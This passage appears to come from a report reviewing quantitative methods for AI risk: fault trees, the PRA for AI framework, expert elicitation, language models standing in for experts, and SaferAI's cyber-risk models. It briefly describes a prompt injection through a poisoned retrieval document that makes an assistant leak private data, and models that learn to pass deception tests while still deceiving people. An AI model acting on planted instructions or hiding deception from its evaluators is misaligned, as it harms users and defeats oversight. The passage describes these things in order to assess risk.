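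Barrett and Baum sensibly put no probabilities in the tree and offered it as a foundation for later quantitative work. Breaking a meltdown down into valve failures helps a reactor analyst, who knows much more about valves than about meltdowns. In 2017, by contrast, nobody knew more about the chance of containing a superintelligence than about the chance of the catastrophe. The AND gate also treats its inputs as independent, but an AI with unsafe goals has a reason to defeat its containment, and a more intelligent one is better able to do so.

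### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues made a fuller attempt in 2025 with a framework called PRA for AI. It includes a spreadsheet that guides assessors through the work and summarizes the risk. They chose to cover many kinds of harm roughly instead of a few precisely, saying they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

A reactor analyst goes through the parts of the plant. An assessor using PRA for AI goes through what Wisakanto and colleagues call aspects of the AI system, which fall into four categories:

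- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the tools and access that the system has, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, the parts of the world that could suffer, such as public health or the power grid

Assessors take each aspect in turn, imagine it at the highest level plausible for this system, hold the others fixed and ask what new harm becomes possible. They consider harm from competence, where the AI succeeds at something people don't want, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people do want. Longer versions of the assessment also cover pairs of aspects. For example, a model that knows a lot about hacking becomes more dangerous if it also has privileged access to a network.

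For each danger, the assessors then trace a risk pathway from an aspect to a harm. In one example, an AI assistant can add outside documents to the database it searches. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant later retrieves it while answering an ordinary question and forwards private data to the attacker. Assessors can work forwards from the aspect, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, on the PRA for AI website, suggests initiating events to replace the broken pipe, including a hostile user getting past the model's refusals, fine-tuning that changes its behaviour and a sudden jump in its capabilities.

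Some pathways continue well beyond the first victim, and Wisakanto and colleagues list ways in which a harm can spread or grow. For instance, if many hospitals adopt similar diagnostic models, the same group of patients could receive worse care at all of them. The framework treats this as part of the risk from the model, even though no single hospital would see more than a small bias.

Each pathway gets a severity level from 1 to 6:

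| Level | Name | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 | Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3 | Severe | 700 | $7 billion | The attacks of September 11, 2001 |
| 4 | Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
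| 6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding: 21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270 and so on. The damage figure for level 4 should probably be $400 billion, since the levels around it all come to $10 million per death.

Each pathway also gets a likelihood level from 0 to 8. Level 8 means a chance of at least 1 in 10 during the assessment period, level 7 means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each lower level down to 1 covers the next tenfold range. Level 0 means less than one in a trillion, so chances between one in a trillion and one in 100 million have no level. Some of the examples for assessors are also wrong. The table lists rolling two sixes three times in a row under level 6, which runs from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, but the chance is 1 in 46,656.

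To find the likelihood, assessors break the pathway into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple version with three factors:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

For the bank theft with restricted access to the model, the three factors are 70%, 10% and 20%, whose product is 1.4%, or likelihood level 7. If the thieves take $300 million, the loss is severity level 2. A lookup table converts these two levels into a risk level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 9.

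The spreadsheet collects the results in a report card, which shows the highest risk level of any pathway, both for each group of aspects and overall. A second output counts the pathways at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a third records the assumptions and evidence behind every estimate. Team members first make their estimates separately and then discuss large differences. If they still disagree, the framework uses the highest estimate to avoid understating the risk.

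### What the bands achieve

Nobody can defend an estimate of 1.4% for the bank theft over 1.1% or 2%, and using a band makes that obvious. The lookup table also corrects a weakness of failure mode and effects analysis, which tends to rank rare disasters last. In PRA for AI, a level 6 catastrophe with a one in 100 million chance gets a risk level of 6, while an almost certain plane crash gets 5.

But bands can hide uncertainty as well as express it. If an assessor can place each of three factors only within a tenfold range, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range, but a single likelihood level covers only a tenfold one. Risk levels also respond unevenly to changes in probability. If anyone can download the model, the theft's probability rises ninefold, from 1.4% to 12.6%, which puts it at likelihood level 8, but its risk level is still 5. If access stayed restricted and the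 chance of misuse were 6% instead of 10%, the probability would fall only from 1.4% to 0.84%, yet the risk level would drop to 4.

The report card departs further from PRA by taking the maximum across pathways, whereas a fault tree combines the probabilities of separate routes to the same event. Twenty independent pathways that each have a 5% chance of causing a $300 million loss give a 64% chance of at least one such loss, but the report card shows the same risk level for all twenty as for one. The count of pathways shows the difference, which a regulator would miss by comparing only the headline numbers of two models.

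### No parts with known failure rates

A failure probability of 1% in a traditional fault tree often comes from a simple calculation. If a standby valve fails about once in 50 years and engineers test it every year, a fault goes undetected for half a year on average, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time (0.02 × 1 ÷ 2). The calculation works because the valve is a separate part, there are records of many similar valves, and a test shows whether the valve has failed.

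A neural network has nothing equivalent, as Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore divide up the system's characteristics and the route to harm instead of its internal parts. Assessors then support their judgements about each step with whatever evidence they have. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors can use that rate as partial evidence for one step, adjusting it for how closely the test resembled real use.

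This gives assessors a starting point, but "planning ability" has no failure rate, and they must still use judgement to adjust the 30%. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their results may not be fully reproducible, but argue that a documented estimate to the nearest order of magnitude is a better basis for decisions than calling a risk "plausible". PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists subjective probabilities first among the framework's weaknesses and adds that the ready-made examples may narrow assessors' thinking.

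A commenter on SaferAI's post doubts that multiplying many judged factors estimates AI risk more accurately than asking experts directly how much damage they expect, and notes that nuclear risk estimates rely much more on modelling. The commenter is probably right about accuracy when experts know no more about the factors than about the total. The commenter still sees value in having experts explain their predictions, because other people can then check them. This is the best argument for PRA for AI in its current form, since a critic can dispute the 10% chance of misuse even if nobody can verify the 1.4%.

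*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is more pessimistic. MIRI wants an international ban on building superintelligence. The essay's writer, a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, doesn't mention PRA for AI but discusses the broader type of assessment that includes it. Safety engineers usually have years of data and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. The writer concludes that traditional methods mostly fail for the long-term effects of AI that is smarter than people.

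The essay's most useful point for fault trees concerns hidden failures, which nobody notices in normal operation. A flat tyre is evident, but a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. Engineers deal with hidden failures by testing, as with the valve, which cannot learn to pass its annual inspection. But if developers train a model until it passes tests for deception, they may teach it to recognise and pass the tests while it still deceives people elsewhere. This would turn an evident failure into a hidden one and make the test results that an assessor would put into the tree look better.

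The writer is probably Joe Rogero, who co-wrote the PRA for AI paper. His MIRI staff profile, *Joe Rogero*, describes him as a former reliability engineer who has consulted for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, the group behind the framework. If he is the writer, one of the framework's authors doubts that methods like it can handle the most extreme risks. That doubt fits the paper's description of the framework as a set of incremental improvements.

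There is little evidence yet of how well the framework performs. Specialists from high-risk industries who reviewed drafts liked how it breaks down scenarios and asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. Jackson and colleagues call the method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them. An early test version of the spreadsheet came out in late 2024. In August 2025 the PRA for AI website still listed a detailed case study of an AI model as an upcoming feature, and nobody appears to have published a completed assessment since. A modest first trial would be to have several teams assess the same model and compare the risk levels they assign.

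## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

A risk model of the bank theft needs the chance that a criminal group gets hold of a restricted AI model, the number of attacks it makes and the amount it steals. Nobody has the records to calculate these figures. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) relies on experts because there is so little data on harm people have done with AI. Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking them, in which the organisers define each quantity, collect numerical estimates with ranges and combine the answers by a fixed rule.

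Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, say the ideal question for experts concerns something that could be measured in theory but not in practice, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. One such question is how likely AI-written malware is to get past a company's defences. How many criminals will take up AI is a less suitable question because it depends on what people choose to do, and Colson and Cooke warn that nobody may have expertise in predicting such outcomes.

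### The Delphi technique

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, including the arguments behind unusually high or low answers. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers stabilise. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with an eminent colleague, but the group can still agree on a wrong answer.

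A three-round study typically takes three to four months. One American assessment of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. Reactors change little in that time, but the length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months, so an expert panel's answers about AI may be out of date by the time it finishes.

### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a shorter version of Delphi that grew out of work on biosecurity for the Australian government. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend 10 to 20 participants with varied backgrounds, because age, publications and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well.

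In the first round, each expert answers four questions about a quantity, in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The extremes come first so that experts don't fix on a best guess and then add a little on either side. Because the experts choose different confidence levels, the analyst rescales their ranges to a common one. If B is the best guess, L the lowest value, U the highest, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the new range runs from

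B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C

Suppose an expert estimates that thieves would take $3 million from a bank, and is 60% confident that the amount would be between $1 million and $9 million. Scaled to 80% confidence, the range becomes $0.33 million to $11 million. Experts are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves, although asking everyone for an 80% range would be simpler.

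The experts then see each other's answers and discuss them. They don't have to agree. The discussion lets them share evidence and check whether they have understood the question in the same way. Each then gives a second private estimate. In one exercise, experts estimated the density of starfish on a reef. All but one said 0.5 or less, but the exception raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14.

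### Cooke's method

IDEA normally gives every expert equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on calibration questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon learn, but the experts don't know.

For each question, experts give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If an expert is well calibrated, the true value should fall outside the range between the lowest and highest about one time in ten. Colson and Cooke consider an expert who answers ten questions. A well-calibrated expert has a 0.07 chance of three or more true values falling outside the ranges, a 0.01 chance of four or more, and a 0.002 chance of five or more. The full accuracy score is a probability of this kind that also takes account of the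 middle value.

An expert could score well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges, so there is a second score for information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The weight is proportional to the product:

weight ∝ accuracy × information

Suppose Ann scores 0.5 for accuracy and 1 for information, while Ben, whose ranges are much narrower, scores 0.01 and 3. The products are 0.5 and 0.03, so Ann gets 94% of the weight. Accuracy scores vary far more than information scores, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. Analysts usually also set a minimum accuracy score, and experts below it get no weight.

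### Does weighting help?

Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate.

The early evidence for Cooke's solution was weaker than it looked. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), his weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But the researchers judged the results by Cooke's own scores and on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

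*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) dealt with the second problem by setting the weights with 80% of the calibration questions in each study and testing them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies. They were slightly less accurate but gave much narrower ranges. The test still used Cooke's scores, and Cooke is not a neutral judge of them.

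The same paper also measured how far each method's central estimate was from the truth. Averaging the experts' middle values, the simplest method, gave errors 1.65 times as large as Cooke's weighting and 1.46 times as large as an equal-weight combination of the experts' full distributions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining their full distributions. Errors with equal weights were only about 13% larger than with Cooke's weighting (1.65 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 1.13).

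Sceptics doubt that a few questions are enough to distinguish good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements, when a typical study has about ten questions. In reply, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. If differences between experts were only luck, the shuffled panels would have looked like the real ones, but they didn't. So some experts are better than others, but researchers who use only ten questions may still pick the wrong ones.

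A simulation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) suggests that experts' weights should not be tuned too closely to the calibration questions. With eight simulated experts and 20 calibration questions, plain performance weights reduced the error on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. Tuning the weights to do as well as possible on the calibration questions put nearly all the weight on one or two experts and brought little or no improvement.

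### The pooling rule

Suppose three equally weighted experts put the chance of a bank theft at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is 3.7%, while the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the product, is 1%. A regulator who won't accept a risk above 2% would block the model using the arithmetic mean and approve it using the geometric mean.

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimate, while the geometric mean is much more sensitive to very low estimates and is zero if any estimate is zero. If the lowest estimate is 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the arithmetic mean stays at about 3.7% but the geometric mean drops to 0.2%.

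The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts are all making rough guesses at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. For a severe harm, there is a good case for the arithmetic mean, because the most worried expert may know something the others don't. The organisers should choose the rule before they see the answers, and publish the individual estimates.

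Pooling ranges is easier to get wrong. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts think is wrong. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and severe mistake, and recommend averaging the probabilities instead, which spreads the result between 0 and 11. In one of their examples, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle values was 533, while the middle value of the pooled distribution was close to the true figure of 200. Hemming and colleagues still average the ends because it is quick and participants understand it, though they acknowledge large studies in which it did badly.

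### SaferAI's panels

SaferAI has used the IDEA protocol for AI risk at least twice. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the first attempt, a two-hour online pilot. Experts saw a hacking task, assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and estimated the chance that criminals with that model would succeed in creating malware. Of the 20 people SaferAI invited, seven answered every question, and the organisers discarded two experts' answers because they had misread what they were being asked.

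SaferAI told the experts in advance that the chance without AI was 25%. Estimating uplift required a common baseline, but Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background figures until after the first round, because people stay close to any number they have seen. This may partly explain the estimate of 30% to 35% for the AI models of the time.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the larger attempt as part of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The panel covered one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, in which criminals lock up the victim's data and demand payment. The experts gave estimates in two rounds, with an online workshop led by superforecasters in between. A complete set of answers required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons, which helps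 to explain why so few took part.

Murray and colleagues then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average, which is 1 if the widest ranges always go with the largest distances and 0 if there is no relation. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. A low correlation means that one person's "80% sure" may be much less reliable than another's, but it doesn't prove that the expert is wrong, because the whole group could be mistaken.

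Some answers were also odd. One expert gave an estimate a third of the baseline, even though AI was supposed to help the attackers. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI was. The experts disagreed most about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a quantity has no upper limit.

SaferAI gave the experts equal weight. For each run of its simulation, it picked one expert at random and used only that person's estimates. The combined results of thousands of runs reflect the disagreement between experts, which averaging their ranges would have hidden.

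### Language models playing experts

The study has nine scenarios and needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine people had time to provide. SaferAI so had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and compared its estimates with the human ones for the ransomware scenario.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. These errors compound because the risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes and the damage per attack. If all three were 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the actual comparison, the human estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

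The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did. One model played all five, so they had much the same knowledge, which may partly explain the agreement. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI, which makes no sense if the more capable AI can do everything the weaker one can. The other eight scenarios had no human panel for comparison, and only one specialist checked them for implausible values.

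### Later tests of the substitution

Lorenz and Fritz ran a more thorough test in 2026, though it isn't fully independent, since Fritz also worked on SaferAI's study. They first asked simulated panels to estimate quantities with known answers, namely how often various AI agents succeed on three sets of hacking tasks. The panels saw the other agents' results and estimated the missing one. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by about five percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the mean. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the estimates became nearly useless, so the models were drawing on what they knew about the agents. The models' stated ranges were much less reliable, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

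Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot, in which two human groups' estimates had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were only 5 points from one group's. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the two groups disagreed so much.

On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels again matched the humans on probabilities and diverged on the number of attackers and attempts. This time Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans when the hypothetical AI was very capable, so language models don't always underestimate. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. The ransom question was about the amount paid by those who pay, but most of the simulated experts gave low answers because they started from the product, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. Part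 of the gap in SaferAI's own comparison may have come from the same ambiguity.

Giving the models different characters made little difference to their answers. On the ransomware questions, two characters played by the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round and by 0.5 after seeing a summary of the panel's views. Different models playing the same character differed by 4.8 points and then 4.4. Anyone who wants a range of opinion should therefore use several models and look at the first round, before the summary has brought the answers closer together.

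*Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that five language models consistently rated cyber risks lower than senior and specialist human experts did. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models. The weights helped most when some models were unreliable, and simple averaging was competitive when all were strong.

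### Why AI is a hard case

Few people know both the threat and the technology. A ransomware specialist may not know what the latest models can do, and an AI researcher may not know how criminal groups work. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought useful estimates need both kinds of knowledge. Some suggested superforecasters as a partial substitute, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a model helps with one technical step of an attack.

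Good calibration questions are also scarce. An organiser could ask about unpublished test results or next quarter's reported fraud losses, but doing well on those doesn't show that someone can estimate how many gangs will adopt AI. When language models make the forecasts, as on ForecastBench, the answers must come out after the models were trained, so the organiser would have to replace the questions for each new model.

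When language models replace human experts on the panel, AI is assessing the risks of AI. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the experts, and its own score on a hacking benchmark helped to define the "state of the art" whose risk they were estimating. Language models also ranked the tasks of a second benchmark by difficulty, and a human expert checked only some of them. A blind spot in the model could therefore affect both what the panel was asked to estimate and the estimates it gave. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may not accept such estimates, even if they are accurate, because software lacks the standing of human experts.

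A panel that combined human and simulated experts would make better use of both. Simulated experts are cheap enough to test every question on first, and doing so might have exposed the ambiguous ransom figure before any human expert saw it. They could then supply most of the probabilities, since their estimates of these have stayed close to those of human panels. The human experts would have more time to debate the number of attackers, the attempts and the losses.

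## Calculating how much AI adds to cyber risk

SaferAI's cyber risk models estimate the expected loss per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per attack. SaferAI calculates this loss with and without AI. Most of the methods come from ordinary cybersecurity and statistics.

### The borrowed parts

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for expressing cyber risk in money. It divides expected loss into how often losses happen and how large they are, and divides the frequency again into how often someone attacks and how often an attack succeeds. SaferAI uses the same split. It also separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts, because AI could draw in new criminals, speed up existing ones or do both:

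expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. That makes 50 successful attacks and a loss of $10 million a year. If AI raises each of the four factors by half, there are about 169 successful attacks at $300,000 each, and the annual loss rises about fivefold to $50 million.

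To estimate an attack's chance of success, SaferAI breaks the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods drawn from real incidents. The catalogue lists 14 kinds of stage, such as getting into a network, moving around inside it and taking data out. SaferAI chose this approach over drawing an attack tree, the security version of a fault tree, for one typical network because networks differ too much and there is little data on any particular design.

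As in an event tree, the chances of success at each stage multiply, so five stages that each succeed 55% of the time give the whole attack a 5% chance. If AI raises each to 65%, the total more than doubles, to 11.6%. The total is also about 5% if four stages are easy, at 90%, and the fifth succeeds only 7.6% of the time. In that case, raising the four easy stages to 100% increases the total only to 7.6%, while doubling the chance at the fifth doubles the total.

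A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which affect which. Each quantity has a set of probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. In SaferAI's networks, the arrows lead from an AI system's benchmark scores to the stages of the attack and the other factors. When an analyst enters a higher score, the estimates that depend on it change.

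Because experts give ranges, SaferAI combines them using Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, records the result and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose experts think a successful attack probably costs $100,000 on average, but see a 1-in-10 chance that the average is $1.1 million. With 50 successful attacks a year, about nine-tenths of the runs give a loss of $5 million and the rest give $55 million. The mean is $10 million, although no run produces that figure.

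### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. They classify attacks by attacker, target and method, ranking attackers from OC1 (hobbyists) to OC5 (the most capable states). Their example categories give 560 combinations. They remove implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that are already common or that AI seems likely to help.

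The second step is to build a model of each scenario from the four factors. The model includes a stage only if failing at it would end the attack.

In the third step, they estimate the baseline, mostly using data from before criminals widely used AI. Good data are scarce, because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims may hide attacks to protect their reputations. A security specialist therefore reviews each baseline. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, who might miss an error that most specialists share.

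The fourth step is to choose indicators of AI ability. From more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, SaferAI picked Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest exercises, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each factor depends on one of these benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, which is central to phishing.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, which uses human specialists for one ransomware scenario and simulated experts for the other eight. The sixth is Monte Carlo simulation.

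### Nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level was AI as of October 2025, when the best scores they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The "saturated" level was a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected loss with October 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fake business emails | Higher (largest increase) |
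| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Higher |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| OC3 | Overloading an online service | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Higher |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Lower |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Higher |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Higher |
| OC5 | Espionage | Lower |

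SaferAI used Shapley values, a method of dividing credit among contributors, to find out which factors caused the changes. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, raises the chance of success by half and the damage by a third, and doesn't change the number of attempts. The loss quadruples, and the shares are 50% for attackers, 29% for success, 21% for damage and zero for attempts.

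No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police. The increase in risk also did not track the attackers' skill. SaferAI paired small and large targets to test whether AI lets attackers move up to bigger victims, and found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure, the number of attackers grew faster against large sites, but successful attacks grew faster against small ones.

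The two falls are hard to believe, since a skilled group can stop using a tool that hinders it. Murray and colleagues trace them partly to the simulated experts, who argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Because the factors are multiplied together, a drop of only 10% in each of four factors cuts the total by about a third.

The simulated experts also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline. In the Monte Carlo example, an expert who keeps the $100,000 estimate but leaves out the 1-in-10 chance of $1.1 million halves the expected loss, from $10 million to $5 million. The model would then show AI reducing losses from crime, only because the expert left out the unlikely high value. The same problem lowered some factors in the two OC2 scenarios and the overloading attack, so the estimated increases there may be too small.

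Murray and colleagues warn against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They think the results can still help with relative questions, such as which risks to tackle first. Even these comparisons need care, because simulated experts supplied the estimates for eight scenarios, and their tendencies helped turn two increases into decreases. The largest increase is also for phishing, the attack that the benchmarks cover worst.

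The models also assume that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. If the loss is $10 million without AI and $50 million with it, and criminals have only a 1-in-10 chance of getting access, the expected loss is $14 million, not the $50 million the models would give. Murray and colleagues left out the chance of access because attackers could still get round the safeguards on leading models, but they expect it to matter more as safeguards improve.

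### Checking the models against 2026

The "state of the art" in these models was soon out of date. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Working on its own, Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Much of what the two benchmarks measure is probably too easy for an AI with that ability, so the saturated level may now better describe the best AI models.

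This is a problem for the method, because SaferAI chose benchmarks on which no AI was near the maximum score. Once AIs reach the maximum, the estimated risk stops rising even if they become more capable. SaferAI would need harder benchmarks and new expert estimates to go with them.

Counts of software flaws have risen steeply as well. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports figures from the security firm VulnCheck, which had counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November and credits AI with most of the surge. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws also more than doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. But defenders use AI to find flaws too, and a flaw does no harm if its maintainer fixes it before attackers exploit it. The count of exploited flaws is closer than the total to what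 SaferAI models, though it leaves out the number of victims and how much each one lost.

Losses are an even closer measure, but they can't isolate the effect of AI. LEAP's experts expect Americans to report $31 billion in losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is rapid. Even if losses reach that figure, some of the increase could come from ordinary fraud or fuller reporting. The total also covers many crimes outside SaferAI's nine scenarios.

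Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts AI will multiply damage by ten and total yearly losses hardly change, reviewers can see that the model needs revising. A prediction of 20% more damage is much harder to test, because losses vary by that much for other reasons. The baseline, which is the damage criminals would do without AI, is also becoming harder to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals build AI into their routine work, researchers will have to measure uplift in controlled trials that compare participants who have AI with those who don't.

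Trials like these could test one part of a model at a time, such as the experts' estimate of how much AI helps novices through a particular stage. Investigators' records can show whether a model includes the right stages, but not how many of the recorded attacks would have succeeded without AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted real attacks by ATT&CK category, and Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. The paper's findings cast doubt on the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication is a good measure of the danger they pose. SaferAI's results, which showed no pattern by skill, are consistent with this.

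### A network built around a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for developers and regulators to see when an AI system is approaching a level of risk they have agreed not to accept. Its Bayesian network would estimate the probability of crossing that threshold, rather than a sum of money, and includes defences as well as attackers' abilities.

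Their illustration concerns whether an employee opens a malicious email. A much smaller version, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Can AI write convincing emails? | Email filter | Chance that an employee opens the email |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | 30% |
| Yes | Strong | 5% |
| No | Weak | 10% |
| No | Strong | 1% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the AI can write convincing emails and, independently, a 20% chance that the filter is weak. Weighting the four rows by these probabilities gives a 6.4% chance that the employee opens the email. If tests then show that the AI can write convincing emails, the figure rises to 10%, and a regulator with a limit of 8% would have to act. The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If an employee opens a malicious email before those tests are run, the probability that the filter is weak rises from 20% to 62.5%.

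An analyst can combine experts' estimates and field data in the same network, for example by treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observations. If an expert estimates a 10% success rate and the analyst gives this the weight of 20 observations, it counts as two successes in 20 attempts. If 80 real attempts then produce 24 successes, the combined estimate is 26 in 100, or 26%. The expert's estimate matters a great deal at first and less as data arrive.

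Including defences can greatly change the estimated risk. In one experiment that Jackson and colleagues cite, people clicked on 54% of phishing messages that an AI system had researched and written, the same rate as for messages written by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, another AI model detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If a filter did as well in practice, and the messages it missed were no more persuasive than the rest, only about 1.5% of all the messages sent would get a click (0.54 × 0.0275). However, attackers would rewrite their messages to get past such a filter.

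The experiment also shows how researchers can check part of a model. In a 2022 model, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under optimistic assumptions about its abilities. Two years later, the experiment found that AI had already matched them, at a much higher rate. This is useful evidence about click rates, but it doesn't validate estimates of the total loss or the probability of crossing a threshold.

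Jackson and colleagues propose adapting seven validity tests to assess the network as a whole. Reviewers would ask, for example, whether the network leaves out an important variable, whether its results agree with those of teams hired to attack the system, and whether it could have predicted a recent incident from earlier data. So far they have built only small illustrative networks. They found plenty of information to put in them but no standard way to turn test results into probabilities.

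Table size is another obstacle, since a quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no quantities needs a table with 1,024 rows. SaferAI avoids this by making each stage depend only on the previous one and a benchmark score. That is enough to calculate the chance of a successful attack, but an analyst can't use the result to work out how success at one stage changes the odds at any other. Jackson and colleagues' design could answer more questions, including questions about defences, but of the two, only SaferAI's includes estimates.

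### Problems that neither design has solved

Members of both teams helped write the paper on a 2026 workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods, so it is a candid account by people who build the models, not an outside review.

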